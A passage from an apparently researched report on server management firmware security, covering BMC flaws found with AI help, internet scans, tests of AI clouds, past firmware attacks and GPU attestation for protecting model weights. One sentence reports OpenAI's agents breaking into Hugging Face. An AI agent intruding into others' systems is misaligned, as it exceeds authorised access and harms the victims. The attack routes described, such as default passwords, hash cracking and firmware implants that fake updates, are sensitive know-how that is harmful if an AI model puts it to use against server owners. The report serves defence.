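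He also gave eight models the same module of HPE's firmware and tracked twelve possible flaws in it. All eight models reported six of them, and two turned up in only one model's results. Some models overstated a problem or described a safety check that did not exist in the code. Using several models therefore exposed mistakes and found possible flaws that a single model would have missed.

The result was 123 confirmed findings, of which Moore rated nine critical and 14 high. They affect 31 vendors. Dell and the Chinese company H3C had the most, with twelve each. Moore had drafted 35 advisories for eight vendors.

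Attackers need a valid login to exploit most of the 123 findings, but in three vendors' firmware, Moore found four ways to become an administrator without one. Some of the flaws that need no login are length errors like those in AMI's and EDK II's code. One kind is in code that reads a new firmware file before checking its signature, so the check doesn't protect against it. Others come from secrets that the manufacturer built in. Supermicro, for example, encrypts stored passwords with the same key in all its controllers, while Lenovo's newer controllers each keep their own key in a security chip.

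Moore also compared how far an intruder could get on seven products, including Supermicro's recent server generations and NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, which many AI clouds use. An intruder could often combine flaws to gain full control of the controller's operating system. Replacing the controller's firmware was harder, and reaching the host through a flaw was harder still. That difficulty gives weights only limited protection, because a BMC's ordinary functions already let an administrator restart the host from a disk of their choosing.

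Moore's company, runZero (2026), lists OpenBMC, AMI's MegaRAC, and the controllers of Supermicro, HPE and Dell among the affected products. The first public batch, in August 2026, contained more than a dozen flaws, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. In September, runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that let an attacker bypass the login or gain extra rights. It is holding back technical details of other findings until the vendors have had time to respond. The company advises owners to limit who can reach the controllers and to monitor the remaining access routes until fixes arrive.

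### From the test bench to a datacenter

None of these researchers reports which firmware AI developers have installed or who can access it. They can establish in a laboratory that a particular version has a flaw and what an attacker could do with it, but whether the flaw puts a given set of weights at risk depends on the version in use, the surrounding network and the machine's settings.

Some of these attacks depended on how the system was configured. NVIDIA's test host had an unencrypted disk and Secure Boot turned off. A password on the start-up settings would have closed one route to disabling Secure Boot, but not the one that wrote directly to the host's firmware chip. Isolating the management network would stop outsiders from using the AMI login flaws unless they first got inside that network.

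Large operators may also run firmware that differs from the packages researchers study. Moore notes that the largest cloud companies use OpenBMC. A flaw in Supermicro's standard package would not affect them, but one in OpenBMC's shared code might, unless they had already changed the flawed code. Outsiders can't tell from a CVE number alone whether a particular operator is affected.

A fully updated server is free of the flaws that researchers have published and its maker has fixed, but it may still have others. When Moore counted his leads in July, 273 were still untested.

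### Why different brands have the same flaws

Many server brands buy their firmware from the same few suppliers. AMI's BMC firmware is in millions of devices from at least eleven companies, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Huawei and NVIDIA. EDK II is a similar shared source for start-up firmware. In another example, a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, lists both AMI and Cisco as affected by a start-up firmware flaw that Eclypsium reported (Sarvepalli, 2026).

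Many BMCs also share processors from one company, ASPEED. Moore reports that two generations of these chips left the factory with hardware connections that let software on the host access all of the controller's memory. Researchers published this in January 2019, but affected parts kept shipping for years. Firmware can switch the connections off.

Open-source firmware has flaws too. Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and H3C all use OpenBMC, the code that Cloudflare decided to move to, and the AMD bulletin shows that it also runs on the controller beside the MI300X. Anyone can find and fix a flaw in it, and one fix can serve every vendor that uses it. But those vendors also share each flaw until they adopt the fix.

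Some flaws recur in firmware that shares no code, because vendors all follow the same standard, IPMI 2.0, whose login procedure dates from 2004. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) describes how the controller sends back a value derived from the password before the user has logged in. Someone who collects this value can guess passwords against it on their own computer, where the controller can't detect the guesses or lock them out.

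Dan Farmer, a security researcher, disclosed the problem in 2013. Vendors cannot patch it without breaking the IPMI standard, which requires this reply. The standard also requires the controller to store passwords in a recoverable form, whereas most modern systems store only a scrambled version that nobody can reverse. NVIDIA's team found the same weakness in AMI's package ten years after Farmer's work. The remedy is to turn IPMI off and use Redfish, which Moore recommends, or at least to give each controller a long, unique password.

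Separate teams also made the same mistake when they implemented the IPMI standard. Moore found that in three vendors' code, the two sides of a connection agreed to protect their messages, but the controller then let the sender of each message decide whether the protection applied. The Supermicro flaws that Binarly found come from a similar error, in which the file being checked can influence the check. Few researchers had looked for such errors in IPMI. By Moore's count, only one flaw in how software handles the protocol was published between 2013 and his own study, a 2021 login bypass in OpenBMC with a severity score of 10 out of 10.

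The amount of code makes such errors hard to find. Binarly (2026) converted a BMC's software back into C and counted 8.9 million lines, compared with 6.5 million for a standard build of the Linux kernel.

To fix a flaw, the supplier has to correct its code, the server maker has to build the correction into firmware for each model, and the owner has to install it. By mid-November 2026, HPE had fixed the EDK II flaw in its firmware for several server lines. Supermicro was releasing fixes model by model, and for many older boards only on request. AMD referred customers to their hardware makers. Anthropic estimated that critical UEFI fixes take six to twelve months or more to reach the machines in use.

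Owners also delay updates. Server makers often put many changes into one update, so a company that wants to fix a few flaws has to accept all the other changes. On a podcast about BMC flaws, Eclypsium's hosts said that such updates can change settings or cause compatibility problems, and that owners need time to test them. An AI company with thousands of identical servers has a strong reason to test first, because a faulty update could stop all of them.

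### Whether AI has changed the rate of discovery

The EDK II discoveries and Moore's 123 findings suggest that AI has made firmware flaws much easier to find. Counts of published flaws give less support to a general surge. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), writing for the chip and datacenter research firm SemiAnalysis in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, expected a surge but mostly did not find one. They counted CVEs per quarter in five pieces of software that AI clouds depend on, including NVIDIA's GPU driver and the AI library PyTorch, and found no clear rise. Figures for the Linux kernel were mixed, with August 2026 on course for a record but June close to the long-run median.

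Nanos and colleagues found two exceptions. Organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software, published significantly more CVEs than a comparison group after the project began. CVEs also surged in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software. The researchers treat both results with caution. Glasswing members can gain publicity by reporting many fixes, and AI software is growing and changing so fast that it would probably collect more flaws anyway. The researchers also ran many tests, some of which could show an effect by chance.

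They suggest reasons a real change might not appear in the counts. People still have to verify what the models find, and reviewers already have more reports than they can handle. Some developers may also see less point in formal disclosure if other people's models will soon find the same flaw. But Nanos and colleagues looked for signs that engineers were skipping the disclosure process and found none.

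The two sets of evidence are compatible. None of the counts in Nanos and colleagues' paper covers BMC firmware, and the paper came out in August, before the EDK II disclosure. Moore had reserved 35 CVE numbers for his 123 findings, so even a complete count would include only some of his work. CVE counts measure how many flaws people write up, which depends on reviewers as well as on discovery.

Moore may also have found some of these errors because IPMI had been neglected, rather than because of AI. A careful team without AI might have found many of them, given time. The EDK II flaw is better evidence that AI made a difference, because auditors and automated tests had already checked that code without finding the flaw. Two companies' models then found it independently within about four months.

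Keeping a flaw secret while vendors prepare fixes is less useful if an attacker's model may find it too, and EDK II's maintainers now argue that secrecy has little benefit. Deciding when to disclose a flaw is harder for firmware than for a web browser, which can update itself within days. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and Nanos and colleagues warn that freely available models make it easy to turn such a description into a working attack. Anthropic's model wrote a fix when it found its flaw, but the longest delay comes afterwards, since fixes take months to reach deployed machines, according to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026).

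## How many management controllers are exposed, and what tests of AI clouds found

A flaw in management firmware is dangerous only if an attacker can reach a controller that has it. In 2026 researchers measured this exposure by scanning the internet and corporate networks for controllers, and by testing what an ordinary customer could reach in AI clusters. They found that tens of thousands of controllers respond to connections from anyone on the internet, and that some AI clouds had left management equipment open to their customers. Nobody has published such measurements for the isolated networks of the largest operators.

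### Moore's scan of the internet

Besides searching firmware for flaws, Moore counted how many devices in use were open to attack. He ran 79 queries on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, with each query matching one type of remote-management device. After removing duplicates, he had 170,869 addresses. His scanner tried 63 network ports at each address, sent several IPMI requests that need no login, and identified the product from the replies. 126,151 devices answered.

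Moore classed 83,659 of them (66%) as BMCs. Another 27,796 (22%) were probably decoys, fake devices set up to attract and study attackers. The rest were other remote-management equipment or devices he could not identify.

The scan used nine tests to identify decoys. One flagged any device that looked like two brands of BMC at once. Another flagged any device with twelve or more open ports, because a limit of ten would have flagged real controllers. The split between real devices and decoys is therefore an estimate. The scanner recorded each suspected decoy and ran no further checks on it.

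Of the devices that answered, 40,634 responded to IPMI, the old management protocol. Moore checked these for three weaknesses that researchers had described by 2013. Of these devices, 24,129 (59.4%) disclosed a password hash to someone who had not logged in, 7,614 (18.7%) accepted a login that carried no identity, and 697 (1.7%) opened a session without any password. These groups can overlap.

The IPMI standard requires controllers to send the hash, but some send it only for a username that exists, so the scanner may have missed devices whose usernames it did not try. A login without an identity may carry no rights, and the scanner checks this only if the user asks it to. For the third weakness, 20,017 devices offered a mode that turns authentication off, but only 697 completed a session in that mode. Counting every device that offered the mode would have overstated the problem almost thirtyfold.

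These counts also leave out Redfish, the newer interface, which responded on 84,765 devices, more than twice as many as IPMI. An owner who turns IPMI off removes the three old weaknesses but may still have a controller that anyone on the internet can reach.

### How the denominator changes the message

The 24,129 devices that disclosed a hash are a large or a small share depending on the group they are compared with.

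| Group | Devices | Share that disclosed a hash |
|---|---|---|
| Answered IPMI | 40,634 | 59.4% |
| Classed as BMCs | 83,659 | 28.8% |
| Answered at all, without decoys | 98,355 | 24.5% |
| Answered at all | 126,151 | 19.1% |

The 28.8% assumes that nearly all the devices that disclosed a hash were BMCs.

The higher figure is more useful to an owner whose controllers have IPMI switched on and reachable by strangers, since such a controller is more likely than not to reveal a password hash. The lower figure covers everything the scan reached, but more than a fifth of that group are decoys, which the scanner never tested, so including them can only lower the share. Neither figure gives the share of the world's servers with this weakness, because an internet scan cannot count controllers that owners keep off the internet.

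The 59.4% is also uncertain, because another slide in Moore's presentation lists 50,945 devices that answered IPMI and 23,288 that disclosed a hash, or 45.7%. The two slides' counts of devices that disclosed a hash nearly agree as a share of all devices that answered, at 19.1% and 18.6%.

Publicity for the research used larger numbers. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, which advertised Moore's talk, said that three in four internet-facing IPMI devices leak "passwords and system data", a broader category than password hashes. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) reported that as many as 75,000 exposed BMCs were vulnerable to the hash weakness, about three times the number that returned a hash to Moore's scanner.

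### A second scan, and two GPU servers

The security company Lava ran its own scan on 6 May 2026. Help Net Security reports that 36,872 controllers answered and 24,650 of them disclosed a hash (66.9%, according to BTW Media). Lava's count of devices disclosing hashes is within about 2% of Moore's, which makes it more credible. But Lava also found its targets through Shodan, so both scans may have missed the same devices.

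An attacker who has a password hash may not be able to guess the password. Lava tested the hashes against lists of common passwords and found a match for a named account, such as an administrator's, on 2,340 controllers. On another 6,240, it matched a weak password to an empty username. BTW Media points out that a match is not a break-in, since the researchers did not log in and the study contains no evidence of what intruders had done.

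Lava also tested two servers at a US company that rents out whole GPU machines and whose published policy allows such tests. Both had current Supermicro boards and still used their factory-set passwords. Each machine's password is different and printed on a label, but all follow a published format of ten capital letters. Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try every combination in about an hour. The researchers recovered both passwords and reported them the same day without logging in, and the company closed the exposure.

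The two servers are the most direct published link between these scans and AI hardware. They show that a GPU provider can leave controllers on the open internet with their factory passwords, but two machines at one provider are too few to show how common this is. Supermicro told Lava that it would consider longer passwords or a wider range of characters for future hardware.

### Comparison with 2013

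The best-known earlier census is *Illuminating the Security Issues Surrounding Lights-Out Server Management* (Bonkoski, Bielawski and Halderman, 2013). Moore summarises its result as about 100,000 exposed controllers, roughly 40% of them vulnerable. That percentage and his own 59.4% measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't show that the problem has become worse.

The 40% from 2013 is a share of all the exposed controllers in the census, while the 59.4% from 2026 is a share of only the devices that answered IPMI. The 40% also depends on which flaws the researchers counted as making a controller vulnerable. In a mailing-list post in August 2013, Bonkoski distinguished flaws that come from the IPMI standard, and so affect many brands, from mistakes by a single manufacturer, such as a developer's debugging feature left in Dell's controllers. Moore's 59.4% covers one behaviour that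 the standard requires. Manufacturers' patches could have lowered the 40% over time, but they would have had little effect on the 59.4%.

The number of exposed controllers seems a better basis for comparison, but the starting point is uncertain. Moore's count of 83,659 BMCs would be a fall of about a sixth from the census. Dark Reading's *New Gaping Security Holes Found Exposing Servers* reported that Moore's own scanning in 2013 had found around 300,000 servers at serious risk, which would make the fall nearly three-quarters. The counts differ too much in makers and methods to show how large the decline was.

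Rapid7 (2013), the security company where Moore then worked, counted more than 35,000 Supermicro management interfaces on the internet. In Lava's 2026 scan, more than half of the 36,872 controllers that answered were made by Supermicro. Many Supermicro controllers were therefore still exposed 13 years after the risk became public, though a count of addresses does not show how many owners were responsible.

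### Inside corporate networks

Moore ran the same checks on 130,448 devices, nearly all of them BMCs, from an anonymised sample of corporate inventories. This sample is closer to the situation in a datacenter, because most companies put their controllers on internal networks. The results show what an intruder could find after getting into such a network.

Hash disclosure was more common there. Of the 72,996 devices that answered IPMI, 61,817 disclosed a hash, which is 85% of that group and 47% of the whole sample. Owners who rely on the internal network for protection may see less reason to turn IPMI off.

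Moore also counted the devices that an attacker could easily exploit without a password. Based only on flaws known before his research, these were 2.0% of the internet devices and 8.3% of the corporate ones. Adding the login flaws from his laboratory work raised the shares to 22.9% and 29.2%. In a second presentation, Moore added default and weak passwords to the previously known flaws, which raised the internet share from 2.0% to 8%.

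He attributes the lower internet figures partly to decoys, which the corporate sample does not contain, and partly to survivor bias. Controllers with easily exploited flaws are soon attacked or taken offline by their owners, so those still on the internet are harder to exploit. Without the decoys, about 29% of internet controllers are vulnerable when the new flaws are included, the same as in the corporate sample. For the old flaws alone, the share is still only about 2.5%, less than a third of the corporate share. This pattern fits his explanation, because attackers and owners had had years to act on the old flaws but hardly any time to act on the new ones.

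Some owners kept their controllers' firmware up to date but never changed the factory password. Moore recovered factory passwords that were still in use on 694 HPE controllers at 84 organisations, and at least 269 of these controllers ran the last firmware HPE released for their generation. Only six of the 694 were on the public internet. Newer HPE generations had almost none of these cases, but Moore tried only the simpler of HPE's two password formats and may have missed some newer controllers.

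### Tests of 25 AI clouds

None of these scans targeted AI companies, but Nanos and colleagues tested AI clouds for SemiAnalysis between April and July 2026. They examined 32 clusters from 25 providers, mostly "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Their customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

The tests were part of a rating SemiAnalysis publishes, and the providers supplied the clusters. Nanos and colleagues looked for publicly known flaws and configuration mistakes, using the access a paying customer would have. They told each provider what they found, and either checked the fix themselves or received written confirmation of it.

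On some shared systems, the testers could see information about other customers because the provider had left its BMC network open. Nanos and colleagues describe this as access to metadata, meaning information about the other customers' systems rather than their files, and do not say how many providers made this mistake. But an isolated management network is the main protection for controllers with unfixed flaws, and a provider that lets customers onto it loses that protection.

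A related mistake involved the DPU, which providers often use to keep customers' networks apart. By default, NVIDIA's BlueField cards trust the host's administrator, who can reach the card's processor over a private connection and even install a new system on it. This makes sense for a company that uses its own servers, but on a rented machine the administrator is the customer, whom the card is supposed to restrain. NVIDIA also offers a "zero-trust" mode that closes this connection. Nanos and colleagues had checked only a handful of providers for the problem and found at least one machine with the connection open.

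### Servers that pass from one customer to the next

Cloud providers rent the same server to many customers in turn. If the provider only reinstalls the host's operating system between customers, any changes the last customer made to the firmware remain. Nanos and colleagues warn about this for DPUs, because wiping the host does not change the software on the card. Wiping the host also leaves the BMC's firmware unchanged.

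At one provider, the testers concluded that machines were passing between customers without being provisioned again, or rebuilt from scratch. They list the lack of automated provisioning for hardware, firmware and operating systems among the industry's common bad designs. They report no case of a customer finding firmware altered by a previous customer, and they do not describe looking for one.

This risk has been known since at least 2013, when US-CERT's *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)*, a US government alert, advised owners retiring a server to wipe the IPMI passwords stored in it, or to destroy the chip or motherboard if the manufacturer gave no method for wiping them. Cloud servers pass between customers far more often than they are retired. Moore notes that providers renting out whole machines disable the internal connection that would let a customer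 administer the BMC without its password. This narrows one route to the BMC's firmware but does not address the DPU.

A rented server can also have outdated firmware without anyone having tampered with it. One low-rated provider failed all four version checks that Nanos and colleagues showed for it, including the check on its network card firmware. Only a handful of the providers tracked security bulletins automatically, and most of the others patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer.

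### Mistakes above the firmware

The most serious failure that Nanos and colleagues demonstrated did not depend on management firmware. At one provider, customers shared the software that controls the cluster, and parts of it were more than two years out of date. Using two accounts of their own, the testers showed that one customer could run programs in another customer's area. Another customer on the same system sold access to openly available models. Its weights were not secret, but an attacker could have read its users' requests or altered the answers.

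Elsewhere, one misconfigured monitoring system gave the testers access to usage data from every customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency. A second provider confirmed that one of its keys gave full control of every machine in the cluster. A thief with that key could read any unencrypted weights in the cluster without attacking a BMC.

These results cannot give a failure rate for AI clouds. Nanos and colleagues published examples rather than a count for each mistake, and the providers knew that a reviewer would be using the clusters. Providers wanted a good rating, so they may have made these clusters more secure than usual. But one provider blamed a missing security key on the rush to get the test machines ready, so some may have been less secure than what paying customers receive.

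### How frontier laboratories rent hardware

According to Nanos and colleagues, the largest AI developers ask for different terms. They rent "bare metal", meaning whole physical machines with no provider software layer and no other customers on them. They insist on zero-trust policies, under which no person or device gets access merely because it is inside the network. They also generally limit the provider to read-only access, so its staff can monitor the systems but not change them.

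These terms address much of what went wrong in the tests. A laboratory that rents whole machines has no other customers on its servers who could break out of their own area, and a provider with read-only access should have no key that controls every host. But the provider still owns the building, and someone must be able to restart and repair the servers. Nanos and colleagues do not say who holds the BMC passwords, or whether the read-only rule covers the management network. Renting whole machines also makes it more important to clean the firmware between customers, because each previous customer had full control of the host.

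This is an industry analyst's account of general practice, and it doesn't cover how any particular laboratory enforces its terms. But it suggests that the laboratories see their providers as a possible route to their weights.

### The networks that nobody has measured in public

An operator that keeps its management network off the internet, as Cloudflare does, would not appear in Moore's or Lava's scans, whether its controllers had the latest firmware or ten-year-old flaws. Finding few of a company's controllers on the internet is therefore weak evidence about its internal security.

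Moore's data also give little indication of what the exposed machines do. He tried to match each controller to the server it manages and succeeded for 2,758 of 87,735. The published totals don't show how many of the exposed controllers belong to AI servers.

The corporate sample does include internal networks, but it is anonymous, and Moore does not report whether it contains any AI developers. The cloud tests examined AI hardware with a customer's access, which lets a tester notice a management network left open but not inspect one that is properly closed. The largest operators presumably normally keep theirs closed.

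The measurements show that these mistakes are common among server owners in general and that some AI clouds make them. It is unknown how often frontier developers' management networks have the same weaknesses. This uncertainty matters less for compute governance than for weight security, because in compute governance the possible attacker owns the network.

Operators could scan their own networks with Moore's open-source scanner, whose tests are not meant to damage the devices they check. A list of weak controllers would help an attacker, but a company could publish totals without naming machines.

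## Attacks on management firmware seen in practice

Attackers have used BMCs to extort money and destroy data, but public reports describe only a few cases. The best documented are the JungleSec ransomware of 2018 and the iLOBleed implant, which a security firm reported in 2021. In 2025 the US government confirmed that attackers were exploiting the AMI login flaw, but did not identify the attackers or their victims.

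### JungleSec and other ransom attacks

In November 2018, owners of Linux servers began to find their files encrypted, with a note demanding 0.3 bitcoin. *Hackers infect Linux servers with JungleSec Ransomware via IPMI Remote console* (Paganini, 2018) summarizes reporting by the news site BleepingComputer, which spoke to two victims. The attackers entered both servers through the IPMI interface. One victim had kept the manufacturer's default password, while the other had disabled the administrator account, so the attackers may have used a software flaw instead.

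Once they controlled the BMC, the attackers restarted the server in a mode that gave them full rights on the host and encrypted its files. Many victims paid the ransom but got no reply.

The attackers in the default-password case needed only functions that every administrator has, so a signature check on the BMC's firmware would not have stopped them. The recommended defences were to change the default password, limit which addresses can reach the interface, and put a password on the host's start-up program.

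Other extortionists attacked HPE servers, whose BMCs HPE calls iLO (Integrated Lights-Out). According to iTnews' *HPE servers targeted by ransomware criminals*, the attackers demanded two bitcoin in one notice, and researchers saw someone scanning the whole internet for iLO 4, the fourth generation. The attackers guessed administrators' passwords, which is easier because IPMI gives out password hashes. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* later reported obvious signs of ransomware on the login pages of 44 of the 7,799 HPE controllers it examined on the internet, about 0.6%. That count leaves out attacks that left no visible message on the login page.

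### The iLOBleed implant

On 28 December 2021 Amnpardaz, a security firm in Tehran, reported malware in the firmware of iLO controllers. It had investigated several incidents since 2020 at unnamed organisations in Iran. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, the attackers had disguised their code as one of the firmware's own modules. The code survived when owners reinstalled the operating system. It gave the attackers full control of the host, but they seem to have used it only to erase disks. They set it to repeat the erasure at intervals, so a rebuilt server would lose its data again.

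The implant also blocked firmware updates. When an administrator tried to install one, it showed a fake update process and then a false version number. But the attackers had not accounted for HPE's redesign of the iLO interface, so infected controllers displayed version 2.55 on the older design of version 2.30. Hulshof's case file for the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, *DIVD-2021-00039*, describes this as the first known discovery of an iLO rootkit, a type of malware built to hide itself.

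Nobody has established how the attackers first got in. They may have exploited a flaw in old iLO firmware, or taken over the host first and reached the controller from there. HPE (2022) said it had fixed the flaw in 2017, three years before the first known incidents.

HPE also said that only iLO 4 was affected. Eclypsium thought earlier generations might also be vulnerable because they lack a hardware root of trust, and that iLO 5 might be too if an attacker could downgrade it to older, flawed firmware. All but 351 of the controllers Eclypsium counted were iLO 3 or iLO 4.

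The attacker is also unknown. Amnpardaz inferred from the operation's high cost that it was probably the work of an advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for a skilled and well-funded group, often one that works for a state. Neither Amnpardaz nor outside researchers named a country.

Amnpardaz was puzzled that anyone would use such costly malware to erase disks, since that made discovery more likely. The company found the implant after the attackers had wiped the servers. An intruder who only wanted to copy data would have had no reason to do anything so noticeable.

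### CISA's listing of the AMI flaw

CVE-2024-54085, which lets attackers bypass the login on AMI's firmware, became public on 11 March 2025. On 24 June, CISA rated its exploitation "active" and judged that attackers could automate it (GCVE, *CVE-2024-54085*, 2025). The next day, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, "based on evidence of active exploitation". US federal civilian agencies must fix the flaws in this catalogue, and had until 16 July to fix this one (NIST, *CVE-2024-54085*).

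It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA's alert does not identify an attacker, victim or method. A week later, on the podcast *BTS #54* (2025), staff of Eclypsium, which had found the flaw, said they had no evidence pointing to any group or country. The host, Paul Asadoorian, had asked a language model for likely attackers and got three groups, which he described as largely Chinese, but he said this was speculation.

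Asadoorian also explained that CISA verifies outside reports of attacks before it adds a flaw to the catalogue. The listing is therefore good evidence of at least one real attack, but it does not show how many there were or what the intruders did after getting in.

Little has emerged since. A June 2026 record from CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the flaw as successfully exploited and its use in malware as unknown. June is when CIRCL's source made the entry, not necessarily when an attack took place. Moore's August 2026 timeline of observed attacks ends with CISA's listing.

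None of these accounts attributes an attack on a BMC to a named state. The case in them that most resembles espionage involves Intel's AMT, a related technology for managing computers, including laptops, remotely. Eclypsium notes that a group called PLATINUM used AMT to communicate with its malware, bypassing the host's firewall.

### No known case involving model weights or chip rules

As of early December 2026, none of these sources describes anyone using management firmware to steal model weights or evade a rule on AI chips. Moore's list of evidence that attackers exploit BMCs includes no AI company. Eclypsium, which sells products that protect firmware, argues that AI datacenters are attractive targets and that states and criminals probably know what a BMC could give them, but it cites no incident at an AI datacenter.

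The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that chip rules are hard to evade. Most of the proposed mechanisms exist only as designs, so owners have had few to evade, and an owner who evaded one would not report it.

A company might never find out that its weights were stolen, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place and working.

Attackers may also have little need to target firmware. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, through ordinary software. The most serious break-in in the SemiAnalysis tests of AI clouds went through shared cluster software. An attacker who can get in this way gains little by also attacking a BMC.

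This is evidence that firmware is not the weakest point at AI companies today. It is less informative about a state agency willing to spend months on one target, which could turn to firmware after the company has closed the easier routes. RAND's higher security levels are meant to defend against such attackers.

### Why owners rarely notice

Most security software runs on the host's operating system and cannot observe what the separate baseboard management controller (BMC) is running. The Record reports that very few security products can detect malware at this level. Eclypsium also says that network monitoring cannot see a compromised BMC. That seems too strong, because the BMC's traffic still passes through equipment that the owner can monitor.

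An intruder who controls the firmware can also falsify what the controller reports about itself, including its user list and logs. iLOBleed's false version number would have satisfied an administrator who checked only that the update had worked.

Some attacks leave no unusual traces because an intruder who logs in with a default password, or one cracked from a disclosed hash, looks like an administrator.

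After a flaw becomes public, owners may still not know which of their machines have it. Server makers adapt AMI's firmware and give it their own version numbers, so a version number does not reliably show whether a controller has CVE-2024-54085. Vlad Babkin, who found the flaw, said on Eclypsium's podcast that the only precise test is to try to exploit it. He added that some older servers will probably never get a fix.

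CISA's catalogue also misses many attacks. To qualify, a flaw needs a CVE number and, in most cases, a patch, so break-ins that use default passwords do not count. The catalogue has also missed flaws that did qualify. Moore calls CVE-2017-12542 the most exploited iLO flaw and dates attacks on it to 2017 and 2018, but the catalogue had no BMC flaw until it added the AMI flaw in 2025. Age does not explain the omission, because the alert that announced the AMI flaw also added a Fortinet flaw with a 2019 identifier.

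### Rarely used, or rarely detected

On the podcast, Babkin said the first listing took so long partly because attackers seldom use BMCs. The AMI flaw is easy to exploit, but an attacker first has to reach the controller, and datacenters with many BMCs usually keep them on separate networks. He also said earlier flaws took more work to exploit, such as guessing passwords or writing complex attack programs.

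The other explanation is that earlier attacks went undetected. Asadoorian preferred this one because so few people had been looking.

Part of Babkin's argument that these attacks are rarely used has since weakened. He guessed that about 15,000 BMCs were reachable from the internet, but Moore's 2026 scan found more than five times as many. Large datacenters may still isolate their BMCs, so the higher count matters more for ordinary server owners than for AI developers.

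The right explanation for the small number of reports probably depends on what the attacker wants. Victims notice ransomware or an erased disk. They may not trace the attack to the BMC, but if criminals were attacking thousands of servers this way, more cases like JungleSec would probably have come to light. The scarcity of reports suggests that this kind of attack is uncommon.

The same argument does not work for spying. A server keeps running normally after someone copies its data, and the intruder has good reason to avoid disrupting it. The victims of JungleSec and iLOBleed noticed something was wrong because the attackers wanted money or destruction. A thief of model weights would want neither, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often such thefts happen.

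A theft of weights could still leave a trace in network traffic, because the thief has to move very large files out of the datacenter. A developer that limits and records outgoing traffic might notice the transfer however the thief got in, but could not tell from the traffic alone that firmware was involved.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The most direct way to check whether attackers have already got into controllers would be to copy the firmware from a large sample in use and compare it with the manufacturers' originals. The internet scans show only whether an attacker could get in.

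After finding iLOBleed, Amnpardaz released an open-source tool for HPE's iLO controllers. According to Padvish's page about the tool, *What is iLO?*, it extracts the firmware and checks it against a list of genuine versions. This can reveal any alteration, including previously unseen malware. However, if an infected controller supplies the copy of the firmware, the intruder could falsify it, just as iLOBleed falsified the version number. Reading the storage chip directly avoids this, but someone has to do it by hand on each server.

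If a broad survey of this kind found almost no altered firmware, that would be strong evidence that attackers rarely leave implants in BMCs. It would not rule out attackers like the JungleSec group, who used the controller's normal functions. To find those, owners need logs stored outside the controller, where an intruder cannot erase them. Eclypsium recommends monitoring iLO's audit logs to catch malicious changes early.

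The operators of the decoys that Moore's scan found may have records of how often attackers try to break into what looks like a BMC, though these would cover only the public internet.

CISA, or whoever reported the attacks to it, also has some evidence about how attackers used the AMI flaw. Asadoorian said he wanted the forensic data to learn what the intruders did after bypassing the login. If they only installed ransomware, the case would resemble JungleSec, but if they stayed hidden and copied data, it would be the first public evidence of the kind of attack that most threatens model weights.

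## How attestation checks a machine's firmware

The iLOBleed implant could fake a firmware update because the infected controller was the only source of information about its own firmware. In attestation, a component that is much harder to alter signs a report on the firmware, so a verifier elsewhere can detect changes even if whoever controls the server wants to hide them. Old firmware with a known flaw can still pass unless someone has withdrawn approval for it, and the report may not change if an attacker takes over approved firmware while it is running. The verifier must also trust whoever holds the manufacturer's signing keys.

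### From the factory to the released key

NVIDIA's H100 GPU is a useful example because researchers have traced most of its attestation process. NVIDIA documents little of it, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* from patents, open-source code and messages they intercepted on a working server.

Attestation starts in the factory, where NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses inside each chip. Nobody can change this key afterwards, and only a security processor within the GPU can use it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

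On boards with an ERoT, the separate security chip, both that chip and start-up code built permanently into the GPU check the first piece of GPU firmware at the start of secure boot. The GPU also measures its firmware and combines some of the measurements with its built-in secret to create a second key, the attestation key. The GPU uses the factory key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

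The verifier is a program that the owner of the weights trusts, and it can run in a protected area on the same server or as an online service. It then generates a random 32-byte number, called a nonce, and asks the GPU for a report that includes it. The GPU returns the nonce and its measurements, signed with the attestation key. Since the nonce is new each time, an attacker cannot record a good report and replay it after altering the firmware.

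The verifier has to establish that the signature came from a real GPU. The attestation key's certificate is part of a chain of five that ends at NVIDIA's root certificate. The GPU's driver supplies the root certificate, but a compromised driver could supply a false one, so the verifier uses its own copy. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component. A hash is useful only if there is an expected value to compare it with, so NVIDIA publishes signed reference values for each release of its GPU driver and firmware. NVIDIA says these values cover the firmware, the hardware configuration, the microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU, and some of the running GPU's state. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads the reference values for those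 versions, and compares them with the hashes.

Correct firmware can still run in an unsafe mode, so attestation checks more than firmware hashes. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate results for the report's signature, the nonce, the certificates and the measurements, and for whether secure boot is on and whether GPU debugging is off.

Attestation protects the weights only if access to them depends on the result. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes one way to do this. The developer stores the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server. A program in the machine's protected area creates a temporary pair of keys and puts the public one in its signed report. If the report passes, the key server encrypts the decryption key so that only the matching private key can open it, and sends it back.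 The host and the network carry this message but can't read it. If the report fails, the key server sends nothing and the machine holds only encrypted weights.

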